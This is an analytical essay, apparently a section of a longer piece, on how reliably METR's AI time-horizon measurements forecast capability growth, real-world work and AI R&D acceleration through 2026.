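A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting once models score close to 100%. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

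METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. The next table projects that figure forward 346 days, to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at three growth rates. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time | Time horizon in February 2026 |
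|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, as known in early 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| Trend since 2024, older set of tasks | 109 days | 9.0 hours |
| Trend since 2024, newer set of tasks | 89 days | 14.8 hours |
| METR's measurement | | About 12 hours |

The 89-day rate came closest in proportion, but nobody could have used it or the 109-day rate in February 2025. METR calculated both in January 2026 from models that included several released during the year being forecast. The only real forecast in the table is the one based on the long-run trend. It was too low by a factor of nearly four, or about six months behind at the actual rate of progress.

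METR also changed its method during the year. In January 2026 it expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March it corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the 60 minutes and the 12 hours don't come from exactly the same method. The measurements are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR gives 320 minutes with a 95% range from 170 to 729. Errors of that size could explain the gap between 12 hours and 15, but probably not the gap between 12 hours and 3.

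The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some people failed to finish. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, for example, every model's time horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. At one doubling every four months, an error of 2.3 times would shift dates by only about five months. The growth rate could change, though, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary skilled worker. ErnestScribbler did not have the data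 to check this.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon still grew faster, doubling about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who had known Fithian's result in early 2025 might reasonably have expected growth to slow as models moved beyond 30-minute tasks.

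Success also depends on task length in a more complicated way than the model of independent steps implies. Under that model, the longest task a system completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. When METR first tested GPT-5, the 80% length was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% length of 137 minutes. Tasks of the same length must differ considerably in difficulty, so a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours isn't necessarily reliable on one-hour tasks.

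The 80% figures show how easily people can misjudge a forecast before it comes due. *AI 2027*'s fastest curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. In August of that year, a commenter on the LessWrong discussion called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would do eight times better by the end of the year. None did, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, a few months later than the curve predicted.

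### Past sixteen hours

Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that level are unreliable. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

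When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve past the data to find where it would cross 50%. Suppose a model solves 90% of two-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks. Extending an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses gives a time horizon of 32 hours. If it had solved 70% of the eight-hour tasks, the horizon would be 19 hours, and at 80% it would be 86 hours. With only 31 long tasks, chance alone could easily move the success rate by five percentage points.

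Estimates of how much human work AI can do diverged after METR's measurements ended. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the end of those measurements, and mentions studies suggesting that AI can now do 17 weeks of human work or more. Naam reports an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. At 40 hours a week, 17 weeks is about twenty times as long.

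METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even so, the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, which makes sense because people have to grade every answer and may disagree.

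### Test tasks and real work

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's original tasks came from programming and AI research. They don't measure how many jobs AI could do. Computers also have to be able to check the answers, which favours tasks with a clear goal. When METR split these original tasks by messiness, no model it had tested by then succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR considered those tasks more like real work.

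Naam compared the benchmark trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding forecasts from benchmark trends are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people with general skills, and a specialist might do some of the tasks up to ten times faster. Dividing the forecasts by ten would still leave them three or four times as long as Naam's estimates. Naam also raised the OpenAI figure to account for vague or impossible tasks, so the gap in the raw data is wider.

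Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing, since the 80% length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, forecasters can't correct for the gap by multiplying by a fixed factor, the way a buyer can correct for a known bias in cost estimates.

Other figures from the same company show faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at these modest success rates at least doubled in seven months. The length they can handle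 reliably may be growing more slowly. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, so a manager could not decide which jobs to hand over from even a correct forecast of the average.

Adoption has been slower than the benchmark scores might suggest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large firms were using AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Individuals have adopted AI faster. Half of American adults now use chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023, according to Pew Research Center figures in MIT Technology Review Japan's *米国で広がるAIへの反感、本当に嫌われているのは何か？*.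 Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would have helped very little in predicting any of these numbers.

### What could break the trend

The record of forecasts counts against premise 4 for broad measures of capability about a year ahead, because people who extended recent trends in the Epoch index came close without a theory. It mostly supports the premise for particular abilities, for real work and for anything beyond the range researchers have measured. Extending a trend also assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing as it has, and in 2026 there were signs that this growth was changing.

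From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this to the use of AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI).

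Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises, METR also said its figure might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Zvi accepts that, judging only by publicly released models, someone could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from one jump. The steady Epoch index fits that reading.

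Forecasts depend heavily on whether the Epoch index is rising by 15 points a year or has doubled its pace to 30. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The time horizon would therefore grow eightfold in a year at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Forecasters who agree on every past measurement but disagree about the current rate can thus differ by a factor of eight in their forecasts for a year ahead.

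*METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and software rewards success. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that share fiftyfold only once. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle over the following year, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

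Developers could also slow down deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. METR's measurements don't cover any period in which the whole industry slowed down, so extrapolating from them can't show what would happen if it did.
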